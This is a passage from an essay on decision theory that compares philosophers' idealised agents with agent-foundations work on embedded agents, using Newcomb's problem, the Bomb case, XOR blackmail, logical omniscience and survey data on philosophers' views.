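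Cooperation can also become stable when computation reduces players' payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, players with unlimited reasoning defect throughout. Each would defect in the last round, so neither gains anything by cooperating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Suppose instead that both players use "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. With the payoffs above, a player can do better only by defecting in the last round, for a gain of 1. That requires a program that counts rounds, which isn't worth having if running it reduces the player's payoff by more than 1. Abraham Neyman had proved a related result in 1985 by limiting the players' memory instead of reducing their payoffs for using it.

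### Who chooses the program?

| Theory | Is the agent bounded? | Can others read, predict or copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simon's satisficing, Good's Type II rationality | Yes | Not part of the theory |
| Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality | Yes | No |
| Lipman's two theories | Yes | No |
| Weirich and Pollock | Yes | In their discussions of Newcomb's problem |
| Halpern and Pass's costly computation | Yes, it pays to compute | Players may anticipate each other's programs, but the programs do not read each other |
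| Program equilibrium | It is a program, but usually computes for free | Yes |

Researchers in agent foundations knew some of this work. Barasz and colleagues, who wrote their paper at a MIRI workshop in 2013, cited Binmore and Tennenholtz.

Program equilibrium comes closest to Demski and Garrabrant's picture, but whoever submits the program is outside the game, like Alexei. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes this as the perspective of "principals who design policies". A principal can be an ordinary causal decision theorist, because the other program reads the program she chooses, and her choice therefore causes its response. She also treats the other principal's program as fixed when comparing her options, even if the other principal is her twin.

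Program equilibrium does not recommend cooperation in the twin case, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players can always reproduce an equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore their input. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that Tennenholtz's theory does not require the two programs to remain identical if one player makes a different choice. FDT, by contrast, assumes that twins would remain identical.

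The theories also lack an account of how a program should reason about its own output while it is running. One could easily add a predictor to Russell and Subramanian's theory by letting the environment respond to the program as well as to its actions. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, a program that takes one box would then score $1,000,000 and a program that takes both would score $1,000, so the designer should install the first. But the best program could be a single instruction to take one box, and the designer can find it by comparing programs from outside, without asking how an agent inside the problem should reason about its choice.

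## Are philosophy's idealizations principled?

A standard can be worth having even if nobody can meet it. Philosophers who defend the ideal agent start from this point, and some have used it to build a serious case for logical omniscience. Their case gives much less support to the assumption that the agent is separate from the world she reasons about.

### What makes a choice right

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes a "criterion of rightness", which states what makes an act right, from a "decision procedure", a method of choosing. In chess, whoever checkmates first wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but they may still advise people to keep promises and almost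 never lie, rather than calculate how much wellbeing each act would produce.

MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as criteria for rational choice. Nobody could carry out their calculations from moment to moment, but that isn't an objection to them, just as a beginner's failure to see a forced mate isn't an objection to the rules of chess.

MacAskill suspects that FDT's defenders have confused a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. When they praise FDT because its followers end up richer, they seem to be recommending a procedure, and which procedure works best depends on the world. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to follow something else. MacAskill prefers to apply one criterion to acts, characters and everything else. A causal decision theorist could then say that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, and that a cooperative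 character is the right one to have if it brings more chances to cooperate. Demski replied that updateless decision theory does have a clear standard, the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. This is also a criterion, though it applies to policies.

Defenders of any criterion can use the distinction to answer the complaint that it is hard to follow, so the distinction can't show which criterion is correct. One such criterion is "Do whatever will in fact turn out best." Decision theorists reject it because it implies that someone who turned down a lottery ticket that happened to win chose wrongly. They judge her by the evidence she had, so they need to explain why not knowing the winning number excuses her but not knowing a digit of pi does not.

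### What the evidence supports

Richard Foley pressed this objection in 1993. If knowing all of logic is an ideal, he argued, then so is knowing all the facts, yet nobody thinks rationality requires that. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, replies with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry also knows that bear cubs mean danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Someone who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would know all of logic, but might still not know facts like the one Cherry is missing.

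Smithies explains the difference with a theory of justification. Experience justifies beliefs about bears, whereas a logical truth itself justifies believing it. Everyone therefore has conclusive justification for every theorem, though few people can use it. Smithies contrasts this with a well-known model in ecology that, for convenience, lets population size vary continuously, although animals come in whole numbers. Ecologists know that this assumption is false, but Smithies thinks that logical omniscience is a true description of ideal rationality.

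Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, gives another reason to treat facts and logic differently. Suppose p is true and you are uncertain of it. A rule to believe every truth would require you to believe both p and that you are uncertain of p. But if you followed the rule, the second belief would be false. Theorems don't cause this problem, because they stay true whatever anyone believes.

The bear example is convincing for short inferences. Extending it to a proof with a million steps requires something like Smithies's theory of justification, which is more contentious. Jackson points out in *Settling the Unsettled* that, on such a view, a person's evidence can support things she could never work out, even with unlimited time. Other philosophers argue that even an infallible reasoner should sometimes doubt a theorem, for example if a trustworthy doctor tells her she has taken a drug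 that ruins people's logical reasoning. Smithies would answer that such news may prevent her from using her justification for believing the theorem but does not weaken it.

This answer preserves the ideal, but it widens the gap between what the evidence supports and how anyone should bet. Christensen imagines proving a fairly complex theorem and checking the proof several times. Betting a house against a nickel that the proof is correct would still be foolish. Smithies accepts that ordinary standards, which allow for human error, forbid the bet even though the ideal standard requires it.

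### Falling short of the ideal

Carr argues that the two standards don't conflict, because they rank possibilities the same way and differ only in what they hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00, but at 5:40 she is still an hour from the library. Given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims about what she ought to do are true. Similarly, a thinker ought to know all of logic, but given that she can't, she ought to do something else.

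Carr imagines a man who infers Lagrange's theorem, that every natural number is the sum of four squares, directly from the axioms of arithmetic. This inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr explains that people need to trust each other's reasoning, so a community has to agree on a small stock of inferences that its members can check. Another community might have chosen a different stock. People also excuse a poor memory more readily than overconfidence, though both are common human limitations. Carr concludes that only the ideal is free of such conventions. This is a good reason to study the ideal, but it also means the ideal does not settle what a limited thinker should believe.

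Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* asks why it is better to be closer to an ideal that nobody can reach. Getting closer doesn't always help, since the second-best candidate for a job gets nothing. As Jackson explains, Staffel thinks rationality is like learning a language, where each improvement brings some benefit. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker can sell her two tickets for $1.20 in total, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents. If she lowers both probabilities to 0.55, she loses 10 cents, and at 0.5 she loses nothing.

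Her beliefs also become more accurate. One common measure of error sums the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If she assigns 0.6 to both rain and no rain, her error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If she assigns 0.5 to both, it is 0.50.

### The theorist and the programmer

Demski and Garrabrant accept that an ideal need not be something a computer could run. In their example, a programmer complains that a theorist's model would take far too long to compute, and the theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they object that whatever makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the thing it was meant to explain. AIXI is much bigger than any world it considers, so its success may reveal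 little about an agent that is smaller than its world. Such an agent needs more than an approximate solution to AIXI's problem, because it also faces problems that are "different in kind".

One of these problems is learning without a grain of truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian learner has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. She starts out considering them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When she has seen ten more heads than tails, she is 98% sure that the coin favours heads. Later she will be just as sure that it favours tails, and she will keep switching between the two forever.

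This learner's predictions are still guaranteed never to fall more than a fixed amount behind those of the better hypothesis on her list. But unlike a Bayesian who has the truth on her list, she cannot expect to settle on the true hypothesis or to be well calibrated.

In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a surveyor wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will read her map and then build the road somewhere else. No map she publishes can be accurate, because the map is in the same world as the builders. This problem has nothing to do with size, so a faster computer would not help.

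### Three bets

A frictionless surface is a good model of an ice rink for studying hockey pucks but a bad one for studying walking, because nobody could walk on it. One can test whether an idealization is harmless by gradually relaxing the agent's limits and checking whether the right conclusions for the limited agent approach those for the ideal one. For logical omniscience, this means giving a limited agent more and more computing power.

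For an ordinary bet, the omniscient agent is a good model even for an agent that calculates badly. For example, a ticket might cost $40 and pay $100 if it rains. If the evidence supports a 0.5 probability of rain, the expected profit is $10. An agent that calculates roughly might put the probability anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, but it would still expect a profit of between $5 and $15 and buy the ticket. With more computing power, its estimate gets closer to $10.

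Now suppose that a ticket costs $20 and pays $100 if some remote digit of pi is an 8. An agent that has not calculated the digit should value the ticket at $10 and decline it. The omniscient agent values it at either $100 or nothing. As the limited agent gets more computing power, it still values the ticket at $10 until it finishes the calculation, then switches to the omniscient agent's value. So the two agents eventually agree about any particular digit. But until then, the omniscient agent's value doesn't help the limited agent decide, and however powerful the limited agent becomes, there will be digits it has not calculated.

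The two agents' reasons for thinking never converge. If the limited agent calculates the digit before deciding, it has a one in ten chance of discovering a profit of $80, so the calculation is worth up to $8. Its reason to calculate gets stronger as the cost falls, while the omniscient agent has no reason to calculate even when it's free.

A defender can fairly reply that a criterion of rightness was never meant to guide decisions about when to calculate. But people still need a theory of when to calculate, and an agent that never needs to calculate is a poor model for one. Probability theory doesn't require the assumption that agents never need to calculate, either. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) builds on Hacking's proposal and develops a Bayesian theory for people who don't know all of logic and gradually learn more of it.

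The last bet is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that always has a thousand times as much computing power as the agent. However fast the agent becomes, it cannot work out the prediction, so under EDT it should take one box as long as its choice is evidence about the prediction. But an omniscient agent that knows the predictor's program and data can deduce the prediction, so under EDT it should take both. The advice changes only when the agent becomes omniscient. No predictor can out-reason an agent that knows all of logic, so the idealization removes the situation it was supposed to help with.

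CDT recommends that the limited agent take both boxes at every stage, and that the omniscient agent do the same. Causal decision theorists, unlike evidential ones, can therefore treat omniscience as a harmless assumption in this case.

### When getting closer makes things worse

Smithies borrows an example from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, he would shake his opponent's hand and thank him for the game. But he is so angry that he may hit his opponent with the racket if he goes near him, so he should leave the court at once. Leaving is less like the ideal than walking over to shake hands, but it is the better choice. This illustrates the problem of the "second best", which is that if someone can't do everything an ideal requires, doing more of it may make things worse.

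Beliefs about logic have the same problem. Suppose you have a list of 100 complicated sentences. You know that half are theorems and half are negations of theorems, but you can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If you give each a probability of 0.5, your squared error is 0.25 per sentence, or 25 in total. The ideal agent is certain about every sentence. If you imitate its certainty by guessing, you will get about half of them wrong, for a total squared error of about 50. Smithies concludes that closeness to the ideal should depend on how well a person reasons, not on how near her probabilities are to the ideal ones.

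Staffel's results about coherence need a similar qualification, because only some ways of becoming coherent guarantee an improvement. The person who gave 0.6 to both rain and no rain could also become coherent by moving to 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If it then stayed dry, her error would rise from 0.52 to 2. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, also shows that a non-ideal agent does not always get the best results by forming new beliefs as an ideal agent would. Philosophers already knew that ideal rules for action could be disastrous for imperfect people, and Staffel argues that the same is true of ideal rules for belief.

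Garrabrant thinks an updateless form of EDT is right for ideal agents, but that following its advice can be catastrophic for real ones. Demski calls this "Scott's Paradox" in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. An updateless agent acts on its prior, but Demski wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or just "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states". An agent that treated one of its early belief states as a prior might bind itself to opinions it formed before it had done much thinking.

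Smithies and Carr can deny that this is a paradox. The ideal describes what a perfect agent would do, and advice for anyone else has to hold her limitations fixed, as with the squash player. Demski wants an ideal to give sound advice to embedded agents too, and he expects better concepts to dissolve the paradox. His model is what he calls a "realizable ideal", such as a logical inductor, which meets a definite standard of rationality and could run on a large but finite computer.

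Demski is right that the philosophers' account is missing something. Staffel says that the theory in *Unsettled Thoughts* can be used to evaluate thinkers but not to advise a particular person on how to change her beliefs, a limitation that slightly disappointed Jackson. Logical induction doesn't supply this advice either, since a reasoner can hold absurd beliefs for a million days and still satisfy it. Bounded optimality comes closer, because a boundedly optimal program is by definition one that no other program would outperform on the same machine. But someone still has to find that program, and an agent that picks the wrong one could do as badly as one that pretends to be perfect. A better ideal might make Scott's Paradox less common, but it probably won't eliminate the paradox as long as agents can misjudge their own limits.

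### Knowing logic and standing outside

None of these defences of logical omniscience supports the assumption that the agent stands outside her world. They concern what a person should believe, although Carr mentions that some of the points extend to action. Even if a person's evidence supports every theorem, she may still have a twin in the next room. Omniscience can also make the outside standpoint harder to maintain. Someone who met Smithies's standard and knew her own program and inputs would be certain of her own choice, so EDT would have to divide by zero to evaluate the alternatives.

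The outside standpoint therefore needs its own defence. The best available is Schwarz and Price's argument that a deliberating agent has good reason to treat her choice as if it came from outside. But their argument doesn't show that other people's predictions belong on the far side of the boundary.

To relax this idealization by degrees, suppose a predictor starts out guessing at random and gradually improves. Let r be the amount in the transparent box divided by the amount that may be in the opaque box. EDT recommends taking one box only when the predictor's accuracy is above (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 50.05% with the usual payoffs, but it would be 75% if the transparent box held $500,000. Below the threshold, EDT and CDT agree, and the agent can safely ignore the prediction. She can do the same in most everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, because the weather does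 not depend on anyone's forecast of what she will do.

More intelligence usually brings an agent closer to the ideal of knowing all logical truths, but it can take the agent further from the ideal of standing outside the world it reasons about, because smarter agents are better at modelling themselves and each other. Demski and Garrabrant similarly expect the outside standpoint to become a worse approximation as AI systems get smarter.

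A causal decision theorist can still hold that predictions about her don't affect which act is right. But if she also asks what kind of person to be, as MacAskill does, she has to take those predictions into account, because the character she develops now can affect how other people predict and treat her later.

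## How much of the disagreement does the choice of agent explain?

Philosophers and researchers in agent foundations may disagree mainly because they have different agents in mind. On this hypothesis, they would mostly agree about what an agent should choose if they first agreed on how much logic it knows and whether others in its world can model, copy or predict it. If so, people who already assume the same kind of agent should rarely disagree, and each disputed case should depend on a feature that only one side's agent has.

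### Philosophers who share an agent

CDT and EDT both assume an agent who knows all of logic, yet philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem ever since Nozick published it in 1969. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked about it in a large 2020 survey of philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward taking one box, 39% favoured two boxes, and about 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

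Specialists agree more, but not completely. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks down the answers by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The survey did not specify an agent, so some respondents may have imagined an ordinary person. But decision theorists know the standard model well, and a fifth of them still favoured one box.

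The researchers around MIRI also share a conception of the agent, but they disagree about whether it should reason causally or evidentially. So within each camp, people disagree even though they have the same kind of agent in mind.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that philosophers don't describe their agent fully enough. This is partly true, since EDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, if the agent knew enough about her own beliefs and desires. But the missing detail is an ordinary fact about the agent, and knowing every theorem would not supply it.

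### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, divides the camps more sharply than Newcomb's problem does. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. Her predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what you do.

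CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left, because if your procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would have produced the same output and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates "Guaranteed Payoffs", his name for the basic constraint that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one. He considers the recommendation worse than anything CDT or EDT implies.

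Demski replied that taking Left is optimal according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that held before the prediction. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing B dollars. The expected costs of the two policies are then:

- Take Left even if it contains a bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × B
- Take Right if Left contains a bomb: almost exactly $100

The first policy is cheaper unless B is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars (10²⁶). Demski says that objecting to this policy because it leads to a fire is like calling a bet irrational because you lost it, when the odds were a trillion trillion to one in your favour.

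Demski's reply uses only a game tree for one player, a standard diagram of the order of choices and chance events, and does not rely on uncertainty about logic. UDT selects the plan with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. CDT also requires the plan to be best from each point onward, including the very unlikely point where the bomb is in the box. A player who knew every theorem, but not her own program, could draw the same tree and face the same disagreement.

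Demski adds that Savage's framework can give either answer, depending on where the table starts. Right comes out ahead if the table starts when you see the bomb and so leaves out the predictor, while Left comes out ahead if it starts earlier and includes the chance of an error. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents get into it, and agents who would take Left almost never get into this one.

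MacAskill doubts that the prior is a good standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Avocado was the better choice according to your prior, but you should obviously eat the hummus. Demski answers that the standard applies to policies. Even before the tasting, "eat whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado whatever happens". The best policy here uses the new information in the ordinary way, unlike the best policy in the Bomb case.

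A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the case does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, your reaction to a bomb did not influence the prediction, and UDT also recommends Right. If the simulated person saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation. If you are selfish, you might reason that the simulation will end whatever you choose, but that you will burn if you are real and take Left, so you should take Right. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, without marking which person in them is "me".

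The commenter thinks this may be a problem for a theory meant for people but not for one meant for AI, since designers have no need to build selfish machines. On this reading, the choice of agent matters in the Bomb case because of the agent's values rather than its knowledge of logic.

### Where the agent's limits change the answer

The choice of agent explains more of the disagreement over problems about mathematics. Limited and omniscient agents put different values on a ticket that pays $100 if a remote digit of pi has a given value, and under UDT they can act differently in the counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The five-and-ten problem, in which an agent's own proof leads it to take the smaller sum, arises only for an agent that can reason about its own program.

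But the camps rarely give opposite advice about these cases. No philosopher recommends taking five dollars instead of ten, and none would tell an ordinary person to pay $90 for the ticket. The standard theory offers little guidance about such agents, so philosophers have mostly left them to others. The choice of agent therefore better explains why the camps study different problems than why they reach conflicting verdicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly separates the reasons FDT has gained little traction among philosophers from his reasons for thinking it wrong.

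### An algorithm or a body?

Garrabrant's diagnosis is the closest to the hypothesis, because it also concerns what the agent is. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, he arranges decision theories along three axes:

| Axis | Options | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent identifies with | Its algorithm or its physical body | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| How it evaluates an option | By conditional probability or by causal effects | XOR blackmail |
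| What information it uses | Its prior or everything it has learned | Counterfactual mugging |

In XOR blackmail, a reliable predictor writes to a homeowner to demand $1,000. The house may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. EDT recommends paying, because once the letter has arrived, paying is strong evidence that there are no termites. CDT recommends refusing, since paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

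Ordinary CDT and EDT both identify the agent with a body and use all the agent's information, so they differ only on the middle axis. Garrabrant's diagnosis of the dispute over FDT concerns the top axis.

Demski would divide the top axis into three positions, in which an agent regards itself as a single physical instance, as all its instances performing the same act, or as a policy. An agent in the second position takes one box in Newcomb's problem but may be baffled by the version with transparent boxes. Demski considers this the only axis settled within his own circle, where the accepted view is that an agent controls the policy of other agents sufficiently like it.

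If Garrabrant is right, philosophers who think of themselves as something like software should be more willing to take one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* uses the survey to test this. Of 18 decision theorists, 67% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, on which a person is roughly her mind and not her body, compared with 44% of all respondents. Only 8% of 12 decision theorists thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, compared with 54% of all respondents. Yet decision theorists are unusually likely to favour taking both boxes. The post infers that either Garrabrant is wrong or decision theorists have not followed their view of identity to its conclusion.

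The samples are tiny, and the questions concern survival rather than control. Someone can believe she would survive as a digital copy and still deny that her choice determines what a second copy does. The figures are therefore better evidence against using the slogan "I am an algorithm" to explain the disagreement than against the claim that people disagree about control.

It is also unclear how similar two agents must be. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who took part in the exchange, asked how to estimate how many extra votes his candidate gains when he decides to vote. Demski would ask how strongly Beckstead's decision correlates with other people's, perhaps after setting aside some of what he knows about them. Demski thinks the answer seldom changes whether a person should vote, because few people vote on the basis of decision theory.

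MacAskill raises a related difficulty by changing the predictor but not the agent. Suppose that some physical process makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to appear in that box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that the process affects the money only because another agent observes it and fills the box accordingly. FDT's defenders would presumably recommend taking one box. MacAskill finds it implausible that the advice should change suddenly somewhere between these cases. Demski replies that a tiny change in causal structure can also reverse CDT's advice. A complete description of the agent choosing would not settle this dispute.

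### Acts, policies and the word "right"

If MacAskill is right that FDT's supporters assess methods of choosing rather than acts, the camps should agree about which policies are good to have and disagree only when a good policy requires an act that is bad on its own. This fits the Bomb case and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem well. It does not explain why philosophers disagree about the ordinary version, since CDT and EDT both assess acts.

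This division does not separate philosophers from everyone else either. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that a rational person can stick to a plan against her present preferences. Some of these arguments evaluate ways of deliberating, then defend acting on a good one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Newcomb's Problem*, describes Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what matters. When applied to dispositions, it recommends taking one box even when both boxes are transparent. Greene can reach this verdict without assuming that the agent has any trouble with logic.

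Elias Schmied has written several essays on the dispute, which one reader compared to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied rejects the comparison because FDT's supporters make a stranger claim, that the act that looks irrational in the situation is itself the correct one. Demski's defence of taking Left supports this interpretation.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes Paul Christiano, who suspects that part of the dispute is about what words like "right" mean. If so, the camps could agree on every consequence and still disagree about what to call rational. They do agree that someone who takes Left when it contains a bomb will burn, and that people disposed to take Left almost always save $100. But the dispute isn't purely verbal, because even if both sides stopped using words like "right", someone facing the bomb would still have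 to take a box, and the two theories recommend different ones.

### Advice for people and designs for machines

Another explanation is that philosophers advise people who already exist, while researchers in agent foundations ask what to build. If this is the main difference, the two groups should agree about which agents to build, and to some extent they do. Schwarz, like FDT's defenders, would build agents that cooperate with their twins. MacAskill thinks that what we should code into an AI is much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT and depends on the machine's computational resources.

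Demski also argues that CDT and EDT, by their own standards, would often favour installing FDT for later problems, whereas FDT would favour keeping itself, and he counts this against CDT and EDT. MacAskill can reply that the best agent to create may sometimes act irrationally. The two could therefore agree completely on how to program the machine and still disagree about whether its choices were rational.

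### Commitment and metaphysics

Schmied published two diagnoses in July 2026. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* attributes the unusual recommendations to cooperation with one's past self, which it places outside decision theory. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series, calls commitment theory mundane and uncontroversial, and predicts that the camps will agree whenever an agent has had a chance to commit itself in advance.

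*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* considers an agent that has had no such chance. A predictor threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. Suppose the secret's release would be as bad as losing $1,000, and his predictions are wrong 1% of the time. Then you lose an average of $99 (0.99 × $100) with a policy of paying and $10 (0.01 × $1,000) with a policy of refusing. But once the threat has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000.

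Almost everyone agrees that you should become a person who refuses blackmail, if you can do so beforehand. The disagreement is about someone who has never thought about it, or an AI that faces blackmail as soon as it exists. Schmied thinks refusing makes sense for them only if some metaphysical claim is true. The claim might be that other branches of reality exist and refusing prevents the blackmail there, that refusing makes it true that the threat never happened, or that you are an abstract computation that helps determine which events occur. If Schmied is right, the camps could agree about what the agent knows and how others predict it, but still disagree about what its choice can affect.

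Demski's gambler seems to be a counterexample, since someone can think a bet was wise without believing that the other results of the dice throw are real. Schmied answers that someone who is already being blackmailed has no clear reason to care how unlikely her situation was. This is a fair point about motivation, but it doesn't show that every defender of UDT holds one of the three metaphysical views. The standard Demski defends for evaluating policies can be stated without any of them.

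In a comment on the post, Dai says that the first account of UDT was open about its metaphysics. It suggested that all mathematical structures might exist, or that an agent might care about them even if they do not. Dai thinks such views suit an agent that ignores how a coin landed, because worlds where it landed the other way may exist too. But it seems to make no sense to say that logically impossible worlds exist. The choice of agent therefore matters here, because the metaphysics that supported UDT for coins no longer supports it once the agent is uncertain about logic.

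### Learning the problem

In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that both camps mistakenly give the agent a finished model of its situation and ask only how it should choose. A real agent has to learn the model, and Kosoy thinks one cannot separate learning it from choosing.

An agent that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and learns by trial and reward will settle on taking one box, because that act brings the million. This happens even if its method of choosing looks like CDT, since the agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

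XOR blackmail is harder because the environment contains a predictor more complex than the agent. Kosoy's solution lets the agent use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. If 1% of houses have termites, one such hypothesis is that termites appear 1% of the time whatever the agent does. Under this hypothesis, an agent that always refuses to pay is guaranteed to lose at most $10,000 per round on average. Another hypothesis is that paying prevents termites. Everything the agent sees is consistent with this hypothesis, but it doesn't specify when letters will arrive, so it doesn't rule out a loss of $1,000,000. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the better guarantee, so it refuses to pay.

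If Kosoy's diagnosis is right, the disputes should be hardest to settle where experience cannot help. The Bomb case fits, since nobody could live through enough predictions to check an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. Counterfactual mugging fits too, because an agent can never observe what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy would let the agent make temporary commitments, whose results it can observe. Demski agrees that theorists should not separate learning from deciding, but worries that an agent might make foolish commitments before it has learned much.

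Kosoy and Demski still disagree about an agent that cares very little about the future, even though they are discussing the same learning agent with the same preferences. Suppose that taking one box now costs $1,000 and leads the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box next time. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at *d* dollars today, taking one box is better only if *d* is above 0.001. Kosoy says that an agent with a lower *d* should take both boxes because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski replies that a predictor able to study the agent's code could predict even its first choice, so a one-boxing agent would do better from the start.

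### The cases compared

Limits on the agent's logical reasoning play a part in only two of the main cases, while most of the others depend on someone predicting or copying the agent.

| Case | Does it require uncertainty about logic? | Does it require a predictor or a copy? | Best explanation of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Causal or evidential reasoning; for FDT, identifying with an algorithm |
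| Twin prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | Causal or evidential reasoning; whether one choice covers both twins |
| XOR blackmail | No | Yes | Causal or evidential reasoning |
| Transparent boxes, Bomb | No | Yes | Whether to assess acts or policies |
| Blackmail by a predictor | No | Yes | Acts or policies; in Schmied's view, metaphysics |
| Counterfactual mugging with a coin | No | Yes | Whether to use the prior or the latest information |
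| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi | Yes | Yes | The same, combined with the agent's limited logic |
| Bet on a digit of pi | Yes | No | Limited logic, which the standard theory leaves out |
| Five-and-ten problem | No | No, but the agent must reason about its own program | The kind of agent; philosophers seldom discuss the case |
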